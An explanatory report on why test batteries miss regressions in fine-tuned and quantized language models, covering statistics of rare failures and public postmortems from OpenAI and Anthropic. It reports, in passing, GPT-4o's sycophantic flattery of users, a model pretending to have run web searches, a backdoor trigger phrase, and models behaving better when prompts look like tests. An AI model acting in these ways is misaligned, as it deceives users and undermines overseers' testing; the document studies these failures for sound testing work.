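The pruning methods in the table above replace half the weights, scattered through the model, with zeros. This saves nothing if the software stores zeros like any other number. The pruned Llama file still took up 15 gigabytes, compared with 5.4 for the 4-bit versions. Some chips run faster if exactly two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. With this pattern the model produced text about 1.75 times as fast, but its GSM8K score fell to 9.3% with SparseGPT and 4.4% with Wanda. On this evidence, 4-bit rounding seems a better choice than pruning an 8-billion-parameter model this way.

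Mixture-of-experts models are a more natural target for compression. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model must still keep all the experts in memory, so removing or merging some saves a lot of space.

Hyeon and Do (2026), in *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression*, compressed two models of 26 and 30 billion parameters, keeping between half and three quarters of the expert weights. The average score on 28 benchmarks fell from 48.4% to 39.0%. With half the expert weights kept, the compressed models sent a token to the same set of experts as the original only 8% to 9% of the time. In nearly all other cases, substitutes replaced some but not all of the original experts, and the resulting errors carried into later layers. Some answers repeated themselves or broke off early.

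Retraining for one pass through 3,000 samples of ordinary web text raised the average to 42.5%, which closes 37% of the gap. Most of the gain was in multiple-choice questions and step-by-step reasoning, while mathematics and programming hardly improved. Such general text may have restored fluent writing more than specialist skill.

### More stereotyped answers

Instruction training teaches a model to say that it doesn't know, and coarse rounding (quantization) can undo some of this. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) used 12,148 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. Each question leaves out the information needed to answer it. For example, a text might mention an older and a younger job applicant and ask which of them is bad with computers, and the right answer is that one can't tell. Rath and Maliakkal asked every question five times and selected those for which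 the original model never gave the stereotyped answer. They then counted how many of these got at least one stereotyped answer after quantization.

| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Rise in perplexity at 3 bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 83.3% |

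This way of counting can only show harm, because a question with no stereotyped answers can't improve. Sampling also produces some new stereotyped answers by chance, but chance should affect the 8-bit versions too, and their rates are below 1%, so it explains little of the 3-bit result. Perplexity was a poor guide, since it rose more in Qwen than in Mistral, yet Mistral had three times the rate of new stereotyped answers. The paper's abstract gives the increase at 4 bits as below 3% for all three models, but its results show 4.0% for Qwen and 10.5% for Phi.

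In Rath and Maliakkal's tests, stereotyped answers rose on average from 17.5% in the original models to 24.2% in the 3-bit ones, while "can't tell" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. The remaining answers, which name the other person, must have risen from 6.1% to 12.7%, about as much as the stereotyped ones. These averages suggest that the main change was that the models guessed more often, with about half of the new guesses going against the stereotype. Rath and Maliakkal draw a more specific conclusion, that the models fall back on stereotypes learned in their original training.

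At higher precision, the changes tend to cancel out in the overall score. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) tested 50 versions at 4 and 8 bits on 13 datasets. Up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased, while the overall score showed no significant change. Answers the original model had been unsure of were 3 to 11 times as likely to change. Bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some groups of people and improved by up to 14.1% for others. A single bias score can hide these differences, so the battery should report each group separately.

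Multiple-choice questions may understate how much compression changes free-text answers. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that a 1-bit model endorsed a stereotype in 28.1% of its open-ended answers, versus 7.7% for the full-precision model. Its developers had trained the 1-bit model to work at that precision, so the training may also have contributed to the difference.

A compressed model's general performance is a poor guide to its safety. Across 17 models, von Rad and colleagues found that the share of general performance a model kept was unrelated to the share of its safety score it kept (rank correlation of −0.04).

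### When the order of results changes

A search system turns the query and each document into lists of numbers, then ranks the documents by how similar their lists are to the query's. Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, found that rounding changes such rankings far more than it changes classifications. At 4 bits, the same image models changed 3% to 6% of their answers as classifiers, but 42% to 46% of their top results when ranking images by similarity. Across all the systems in the study that kept their classification accuracy, 14% to 46% of the top results changed.

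The explanation is a condition on the gap between scores. Suppose that rounding moves every score by at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case the top score $s_1$ falls by $\varepsilon$ and the runner-up $s_2$ rises by $\varepsilon$. The top result is certain to stay on top if

$$s_1-\varepsilon \;\ge\; s_2+\varepsilon, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s_1-s_2 \;\ge\; 2\varepsilon.$$

If a classifier gives its top two classes scores of 9 and 4, and rounding moves each score by up to 0.5, the gap of 5 is well above the required 1, so the answer can't change. A search engine might score its top two documents 0.82 and 0.81, with rounding errors of up to 0.02. The required gap is then 0.04, so the order can change, and any document that scored above 0.78 could end up first. The order can also stay the same, for example if all the scores rise by the same amount.

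Zhou and colleagues found that 85.8% of classification inputs met the condition, but only 3.5% of search queries did. They attribute the difference to training. A classifier learns to score the right class above every other class, while a search model learns to score a relevant document above a sample of irrelevant ones, and nothing in its training widens the gap between the scores of the best and second-best documents.

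The share of top results that changed overstates the harm, since a new result may be just as good as the old one, but the usual averages understate it because newly correct results offset new errors. Compressing CLIP, a model that finds images from a description, to 4 bits changed 24.6% of its top results. One in nine correct results became wrong, but nearly as many wrong ones became correct, so the score fell by only 1.3%. Compressing the search part of a system that looks up passages and then writes an answer also changed between 24% and 32% of its final answers, while accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points.

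Better rounding methods reduced the number of changed results but left most queries below the required gap. Using more bits for the layers that most affect the gap helped further. Classifiers have a simpler remedy because few of their inputs are at risk of a changed result. Zhou and colleagues sent the quarter of inputs with the smallest gaps to the original model and used the compressed one for the rest, which recovered 85% to 93% of the lost accuracy. For search, almost every query would have to go to the original model, so compressing it would have little benefit.

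## What does a passed battery say about tasks it does not contain?

A battery can miss a regression because it contains too few items of the affected kind, or because it contains none. With too few items, it is still possible to put a statistical upper bound on how common or how large the missed loss could be. If there are none, the results are informative only if performance on the tested tasks is linked to performance on the untested ones. That link is an assumption about the model, and adding more items of the kinds already in the battery does not help confirm it.

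### How rare a failure can a clean result rule out?

Suppose that a variant answers 3,000 requests and never once replies in the wrong language. It may still do so occasionally. If it fails on a share $p$ of requests, the probability that $n$ independent requests show no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible after a clean result is the one at which such luck would occur only 5% of the time:

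$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in $n$ answers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. After 3,000 clean answers, that bound is 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 failures a day on a service with a million daily requests. One failure in the sample raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to about $6.3/n$. The rule suits failures that should almost never happen. For ordinary wrong answers, which every variant produces, a non-inferiority test can bound how much worse the variant is than the original model.

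The bound applies only to the pool from which the developer randomly drew the items. If that pool is the service's own traffic, the bound describes what users will experience. A bound computed on CapTrack items applies to a mixture of 28 benchmarks, which differs from what users send.

OpenAI has a method that comes close to meeting this condition. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took random points in recent ChatGPT conversations, kept everything up to the user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Software then searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and counted the known kinds. They point out that with a sample like this, coverage depends mostly on how many conversations the developer samples and how well the search recognizes a problem. Their preregistered threshold for detecting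 a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003% of traffic, which is also what the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations.

Realistic items also have the advantage that a model may be less likely to recognise them as tests. When the researchers asked a model whether transcripts came from a test or from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, passing such tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

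Even OpenAI's sample excluded business customers, other companies' software that calls the model, and every conversation with an attached file. A variant that had become worse at reading attached spreadsheets could therefore have passed.

### A large loss in a small group

A random sample of real requests contains few examples of anything rare. Suppose 0.5% of a service's requests are in Hungarian, and compression cuts the share of them answered correctly from 80% to 20%. Among 5,000 representative items, about 25 are in Hungarian. The reference model gets 20 of them right and the compressed model gets 5, a net loss of 15. If overall accuracy on the other items is unchanged, the total score falls by only 0.3 percentage points.

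With a flip rate of 10%, the two models disagree on 500 of the 5,000 items. The drop divided by its standard error is then

$$z=\frac{15}{\sqrt{500}}\approx0.7,$$

far short of the 1.645 needed for significance. By the power formula given earlier, the pooled test would flag this variant about one time in six, and the developer would need some 69,000 items to raise that to 80%. A non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin would pass the variant, since the upper bound on the drop is about 1 point. It would also be right to do so, because the average loss really is smaller than 2 points. The average is simply the wrong quantity for a Hungarian user.

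Now suppose that the developer tests the Hungarian items separately and finds 16 losses and 1 gain. If losses and gains were equally likely, the probability of at least 16 losses in 17 flips would be

$$p=\frac{17+1}{2^{17}}\approx0.00014.$$

Even if the developer ran such a test on 200 groups of the same size, Holm's correction would raise this p-value only to 0.027, so the loss would still be significant. The 5,000 answers therefore contain clear evidence of a severe loss, even though their total did not reveal it. But the developer finds it only if the items are labelled by language. Software can add those labels automatically, but nobody is likely to have labelled the requests that quote an earlier email or depend on a leap year.

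Labels stop helping when the groups get too small. Suppose Hungarian made up 0.25% of requests and the developer tested 400 groups of that size. A result would need at least 13 losses and no gains to remain significant after the correction for multiple tests. But the sample would contain only 12 or 13 Hungarian items, and the reference model would have got about ten of them right, so there would normally be too few possible losses to reach significance. The developer can fix this by collecting extra items from the groups that matter and weighting them by their share of real requests when calculating an overall score.

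Trimming the battery to save money makes small losses harder to detect, even in the overall score. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) examined tinyBenchmarks, a method for picking the most informative questions. Ten MMLU questions chosen this way couldn't consistently rank two models whose scores on the full benchmark differed by less than 12.5 points. With 500 questions, the limit was 2 points, the same as for 500 picked at random.

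### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A developer can learn about failures rarer than one in $n$ by measuring how close each item came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a prompt may get a safe answer today and a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. They call the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. Most of the risk usually lies in the few prompts where it is highest. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, forecast how high it will be among many more prompts than they tested:

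1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each test prompt, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful one.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share $S$ of test prompts that score at least as high, and fit the straight line $\ln S=a\psi+b$.
4. In a deployment with $n$ prompts, the worst one should be around the top $1/n$. Set $S=1/n$, find $\psi$ on the line, and convert it back to a probability.

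Because the line is straight, each tenfold increase in prompts divides $-\ln p$ by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the elicitation probability is at least 0.1% for the top 1% of prompts and at least 1% for the top 0.1%. $-\ln p$ then falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 twice more gives 2.05, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should produce the behaviour about 13% of the time.

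Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 900 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 prompts, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, 34% of forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. A tenfold uncertainty in either direction would be useless for measuring ordinary accuracy, but for a harmful answer that never appeared in the test, it is much more informative than a count of zero.

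The same calculation could compare a variant with its reference model and detect an increased risk of rare failures before any occur, although the study didn't use it that way. Someone must name the behaviour in advance, and the calculation assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. The largest deployments in the study had 500,000 prompts, while popular models answer billions of queries a day.

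Small risks also add up, even when no single prompt is especially risky. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

For more common behaviour, Williams and colleagues used its rate in the simulated replies as the forecast. Across 60 forecasts for three releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. These figures cover only the kinds of disallowed content that both methods measured.

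For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many rates had barely moved. The worst forecast was for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Anyone who runs a regression battery on different software from the product's faces the same problem.

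Direct counting also fails for very rare events. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of containing it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a 2026 paper on rare harmful answers, gets around this for a single prompt by altering the model's internal activity to produce a less safe copy. The method samples $M$ answers $o_1,\dots,o_M$ from the copy and corrects for the fact that it produces harmful ones too often:

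$$\Pr(\text{harm})\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[o_j\text{ is harmful}]\;\frac{p(o_j)}{q(o_j)}$$

Here $p(o_j)$ is the original model's probability of writing answer $o_j$, and $q(o_j)$ is the unsafe copy's. If the original would write a certain harmful answer once in a million attempts and the copy once in a hundred, 1,000 samples from the copy will contain it about ten times. Each occurrence counts as 0.0001 of a case, so the estimate is one in a million.

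Other methods estimate risk across many prompts instead of one. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that searches for prompts that make a model use extreme amounts of computing resources, and estimates how often such prompts would arise in a chosen distribution. The method worked on ten open models and two frontier models. However, the estimate depends on the chosen distribution and doesn't account for kinds of requests missing from it.

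### Kinds of request that nobody has sampled

It is possible to estimate how much is missing from a random sample, even without knowing what it is. The biologist Corbet faced this problem with butterflies. After two years of trapping in Malaya, he had caught 118 species only once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) recounts how Good and Toulmin later estimated the number of new species that another two years would bring, by alternately adding and subtracting these counts:

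$$118-74+44-24+\dots=75.$$

A developer may care more about the share of future requests that belong to kinds not yet seen. An estimate for this goes back to Good and Alan Turing's code-breaking work at Bletchley Park, which Good reported in 1953, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025). Let $N$ be the size of the sample and $m_1$ the number of kinds that occur in it exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, as *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman–Yor Process* (2026) gives it, is

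$$\text{unseen share}\approx\frac{m_1}{N}.$$

If we remove one item from the sample at random, the chance that it was the only one of its kind is $m_1/N$. The next request is in nearly the same position as the removed item, so the chance that the sample contains nothing of its kind is about $m_1/N$.

If someone sorts 5,000 real requests into kinds and 400 kinds occur only once, about 8% of future requests will be of kinds missing from the sample. The figure depends on how finely the person sorts. A broad kind such as "translation" will almost never occur only once, but a narrow one such as "translating a Hungarian tenancy agreement into Portuguese" often will. The estimate gives only the share of requests that are unfamiliar, and the variant may handle all of them well.

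A hand-picked battery can't supply the numbers for this formula. HumanEval contributes 164 programming problems because its designers wrote that many, regardless of what share of users ask for code. Every benchmark contributes many items, so if each benchmark counts as a kind, no kind occurs just once. The formula then gives an unseen share of zero, even though the battery doesn't represent everything users ask. To learn what a battery lacks, a developer needs a separate random sample of real requests.

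### Do abilities rise and fall together?

The usual defence of a short battery is that abilities are correlated. If a model that is good at mathematics is nearly always good at programming too, a few tests should show how capable the model is in general, including on untested tasks.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, provide the strongest recent evidence. They collected public scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the possible combinations filled in. Two dimensions explained over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. After rescaling the scores, their predictor estimates the result $z_{mb}$ of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

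$$z_{mb}\approx\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_b+u_{m1}v_{b1}+u_{m2}v_{b2}.$$

Here $\mu$ is an overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the model's general level and $\beta_b$ reflects how easy the benchmark is. $u_{m1}$ and $u_{m2}$ describe the model's particular strengths, and $v_{b1}$ and $v_{b2}$ are how much each strength counts on the benchmark. Given scores on five well-chosen benchmarks, the predictor reproduced models' public scores with a median error of 3.93 points.

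Other studies find the same pattern. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.79 between 12 benchmarks on a public leaderboard from July 2026, with no negatively correlated pairs. A single dimension accounted for 79% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a share of 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. But *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and the hard knowledge questions of MMLU-Pro, though it included pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common.

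These predictions are useful for choosing among models but too rough for regression testing. Their median error is 3.93 points, and that figure counts the five measured scores as predictions with no error. A developer can't rule out a 2-point drop with an estimate that is typically 4 points off. The predictor is also less reliable at ordering models with close scores, and a variant usually differs from its reference model by less than 5 points. It put two models in the right order 92.1% of the time when their scores differed by at least 5 points, but only 83.8% of the time with smaller differences included.

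The benchmarks also leave out much of what a regression battery has to check. The scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected are mostly for mathematics, programming, tool use and knowledge. A developer can't use them to infer whether a model has started refusing harmless requests or answering French questions in English. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say predictable benchmarks are still worth running because they can show where a model fails.

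### Does the link hold within one damaged model?

All of these correlations compare different models, and much of what they measure is the tendency of newer models to be better at everything. In Zhu's data, a model's release date explained about half of the variation along the main dimension. When Zhu removed the effect of the date, that dimension's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range included no fall at all. Zhu also cites *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), in which removing the effect of model size from the scores on an older leaderboard lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

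A variant made by fine-tuning or quantization has the same number of weights as its reference model and went through the same original training, so the differences that make leaderboard scores correlate across models are mostly absent. Similarly, vocabulary and arithmetic skill correlate across a population, partly because some people had more schooling, but a stroke can take away someone's speech and leave their arithmetic intact.

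An example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a model's score on each task is the sum of a general ability, shared by all tasks, and a part specific to that task. If different models vary in general ability with a standard deviation of 15 points and in each specific part with one of 5, the correlation between two tasks is

$$\frac{15^2}{15^2+5^2}=0.9.$$

Now suppose that, across many variants of one model, the changes in general ability have a standard deviation of only 2 points, while the specific parts still vary by 5. The correlation between the changes on two tasks is then $2^2/(2^2+5^2)$, or about 0.14. Scores on the same two tasks can therefore have a correlation of 0.9 across a leaderboard even though, among variants of one model, a loss on one task barely predicts a loss on the other.

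Real variants fall between these cases, depending on what damaged them. In the runs by Joshi and colleagues, most abilities declined together, so three tests were enough. Thede and colleagues found little overlap between their measures, and their legal Qwen model lost multilingual robustness while its usual scores held steady. After compression, performance fell far more in some languages than in English, and general performance did not predict safety.

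Default behaviour is especially likely to change on some tasks but not others. Training can make a model prefer short answers without changing what it knows. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) note in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that even benchmarks for similar skills often rank models in contradictory orders. The rankings agreed better when every model received the same training on each benchmark before being tested. This suggests that models' potential is more uniform across tasks than their behaviour without that extra training, which is the behaviour users get.

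Methods that predict untested results from other models are also weak here because, as mentioned earlier, they rely on similar models. In Zhang's earlier comparison of such methods, one that fits a regression to 50 random items had an average error of 2.9 points on models similar to those already tested and 13.6 points on stronger models. The plain average of 50 random items had errors of 4.8 and 4.6 points. Because the unfamiliar models in that study were stronger, these numbers may not carry over to damaged variants. But a variant is most similar to its own reference model, so a method that relies on similar models will tend to predict the scores the variant had before the damage.

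A developer with records of past variants can check directly whether losses on the short battery went with losses on tasks outside it. For each variant, they subtract the reference model's score from the variant's score on every task, then correlate these changes across variants. Twenty variants would give only a rough estimate, and it would provide little evidence about a new compression method. The estimate would still be more relevant than any leaderboard, because a regression test depends on correlations between changes in scores.

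Short batteries are best at finding general damage, such as the kind caused by a faulty conversion or a learning rate that was far too high. A good result on a short battery is only weak evidence that the model is undamaged in a language or habit the battery doesn't test.

### Equal scores, different models

Two models can also get the same items right for different reasons. Suppose a test asks which of two events in a text happened earlier, and in 90% of the items the text mentions the earlier event first. One model compares the dates and makes a mistake 10% of the time. Another always picks the event mentioned first. Both score 90%. If a tester rewrites every item to mention the two events in the opposite order, the first model still scores about 90%, while the second scores 10%.

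D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the usual source but behave differently elsewhere. The difference can come from something as arbitrary as the random numbers used at the start of training. Developers can't tell from the ordinary test score which of these models they have, because all of them achieve it.

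Swapping the events is a stress test, which deliberately changes something that shouldn't affect the answer, or something that should. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) mentions such tests in medical imaging, clinical prediction and natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. CapTrack's reworded questions are a small-scale stress test.

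Fine-tuning is underspecified in this sense too. A variant with billions of weights can match the reference model on every item in a battery of 5,000 and differ on almost any other input. In practice, large differences are less likely because the variant starts from the reference model's weights, particularly after light rounding. But fine-tuning can replace a sound way of reaching an answer with a shortcut that works equally well on the battery. For instance, if the fine-tuning examples always state the relevant date first, the variant may learn to take the first date it finds.

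Stress tests can expose such a shortcut, but only if the tester suspects it and knows what to change. The model with the trigger phrase, described in the section on fine-tuning, is an extreme case. A tester who reworded, translated or rearranged thousands of prompts without including the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

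## Which regressions reached users although tests had passed?

Developers rarely explain in public how a worse model passed their tests, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so since 2025. OpenAI's main case was a GPT-4o update that it withdrew within days. The regression came from further training, which makes it the closest of these cases to a fine-tuning regression. Anthropic's cases came from the software that runs its Claude models and the product built around them, while the weights stayed the same. They are still relevant to fine-tuned and compressed models because what reaches a user depends on the weights, the serving software and the instructions together. A test battery that misses occasional wrong tokens from a faulty server will probably also miss them from a badly rounded model.

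### A flattering update of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that it hoped would have a more intuitive personality. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

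OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to the rewards used in reinforcement learning. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and of ChatGPT's memory, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A post from a few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says only that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

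The update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, which cover mathematics, programming, chat and personality. A small group of users who got the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. The only discouraging sign came from experienced staff who had spent time talking to the model. Some said it felt "slightly off", but they did not complain of sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

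None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The update scored well on the tests, but testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it and later called that decision "the wrong call".

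The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the training had just rewarded the model for earning good ratings. This part of the test was therefore not out-of-distribution by the definition used for regression testing. The tests also measure which of two answers users prefer and how much they use the product, but a flattering model may score well on those measures too if users enjoy flattery.

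By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, and the rollback took about 24 hours. The faulty version was therefore in use for roughly five days.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process, which should catch the same fault if it comes back. It also promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good. This promise could also help catch behaviours that nobody has thought to measure, though unfounded complaints would delay some releases.

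### Three serving faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them in unusual detail.

On 5 August, Anthropic's software began misrouting some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for prompts of up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. Even a low error rate can affect that many people. If 1% of messages were misrouted at random, someone who sent 36 messages would have a 30% chance of being affected. The actual errors were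 clustered because the software tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, so some users had a whole conversation degraded while others saw nothing wrong.

A second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

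The third fault was in the step that chooses the next token. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely of these, but a compiler bug sometimes made it drop the most likely one. This happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could depend on whether debugging tools were on. In December 2024, Anthropic had added a workaround for a different problem, in which parts of the software compared probabilities at 16-bit and 32-bit precision and could rank different tokens first. In late August, engineers fixed that mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the compiler bug.

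Before releasing such changes, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the system, and gives the new version to a small group first. It says its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Users began complaining in early August, before Anthropic had noticed a problem, but the company couldn't tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback until they became more frequent late in the month. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected the increase with the routine change made that day. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The first explanation, an early notice quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, covered only part of the problem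 and described a single faulty rollout lasting 56.5 hours. Anthropic did not add Opus 3 to the list of affected models until 12 September, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

Anthropic reversed the configuration error on 2 September and fixed the routing on 4 September, a month after the misrouting began. By 16 September, the routing fix had reached all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud, but was still being rolled out to Amazon's. The company rolled back the token-selection change on 4 September for one model and on 12 September for Opus 3, after noticing user reports that were consistent with the bug.

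It has since developed tests that better distinguish working installations from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers that users reach. It also added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Half a year later, users of Claude Code complained again. The complaints lasted six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), and the symptoms varied widely with the date and the features people used. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the symptoms to three product changes.

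| Change | In place | What Anthropic's tests had shown |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower quality, much shorter waits |
| Earlier reasoning deleted after an idle hour, with a bug that kept deleting it | 26 March to 10 April | No fault found |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | No regression |

Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because high effort sometimes made the program appear frozen. It knew the results would be slightly worse, so this was not really a missed regression. Users disagreed with the decision, and Anthropic tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, which largely determined the quality they got. Anthropic eventually went back to high effort and chose a still higher level for its newest model, Opus 4.7.

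Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made an edit. To save users money, Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the code delete it again at every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions probably also made people reach their usage limits sooner, because the system had to reprocess text it would otherwise have cached.

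This change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug was hard to reproduce because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. An unrelated experiment on the company's internal servers made it harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

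The instruction to be brief limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no loss on the evaluations it had chosen. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the system prompt one at a time. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction. One low result among many evaluations could easily be due to chance, but that is less likely here because the drop appeared in both models.

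Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model every time it changes Claude Code's system prompt. If a change might lower quality, it plans to release that change more gradually. More of its staff will also use the exact version that customers get.

### Goblins and a faulty template

A later regression, also from training but harmless, reached users in a similar way to the GPT-4o update. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models used more and more metaphors about goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that no drop in test scores revealed the change. Users complained in November 2025 that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked for the word to be included in a check of verbal habits. The check showed that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%.

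This did not seem alarming until the habit grew further with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. By those figures, mentions of goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in others. The reward used to train that personality had tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures.

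OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it wasn't. The company suspects that the habit spread partly through the reuse of model-written answers as fine-tuning examples in later training. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then and had the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to its programming agent, Codex, to suppress it. Testing a change only under the conditions in which it was trained would miss this kind of spread.

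There are fewer such accounts for quantized models. One fault came to light when Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized models, replaced its files for Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* reports more than 150 measurements of KL divergence and a fix for an error in the chat template for tool calls. The error affected every publisher's files at every level of compression, so it probably came from the template supplied with the original model. Comparing a quantized model with the original can't reveal an error like this, because if both receive the same badly formatted prompt, their probabilities may agree closely while both fail to call the tool.

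### Why the tests missed the faults

Nobody was measuring the sycophancy or the goblins, so more test items of the same kinds would not have exposed either behaviour. The instruction to be brief is a milder case, because a test that could reveal the damage existed, but Anthropic had not included it in its pre-release tests.

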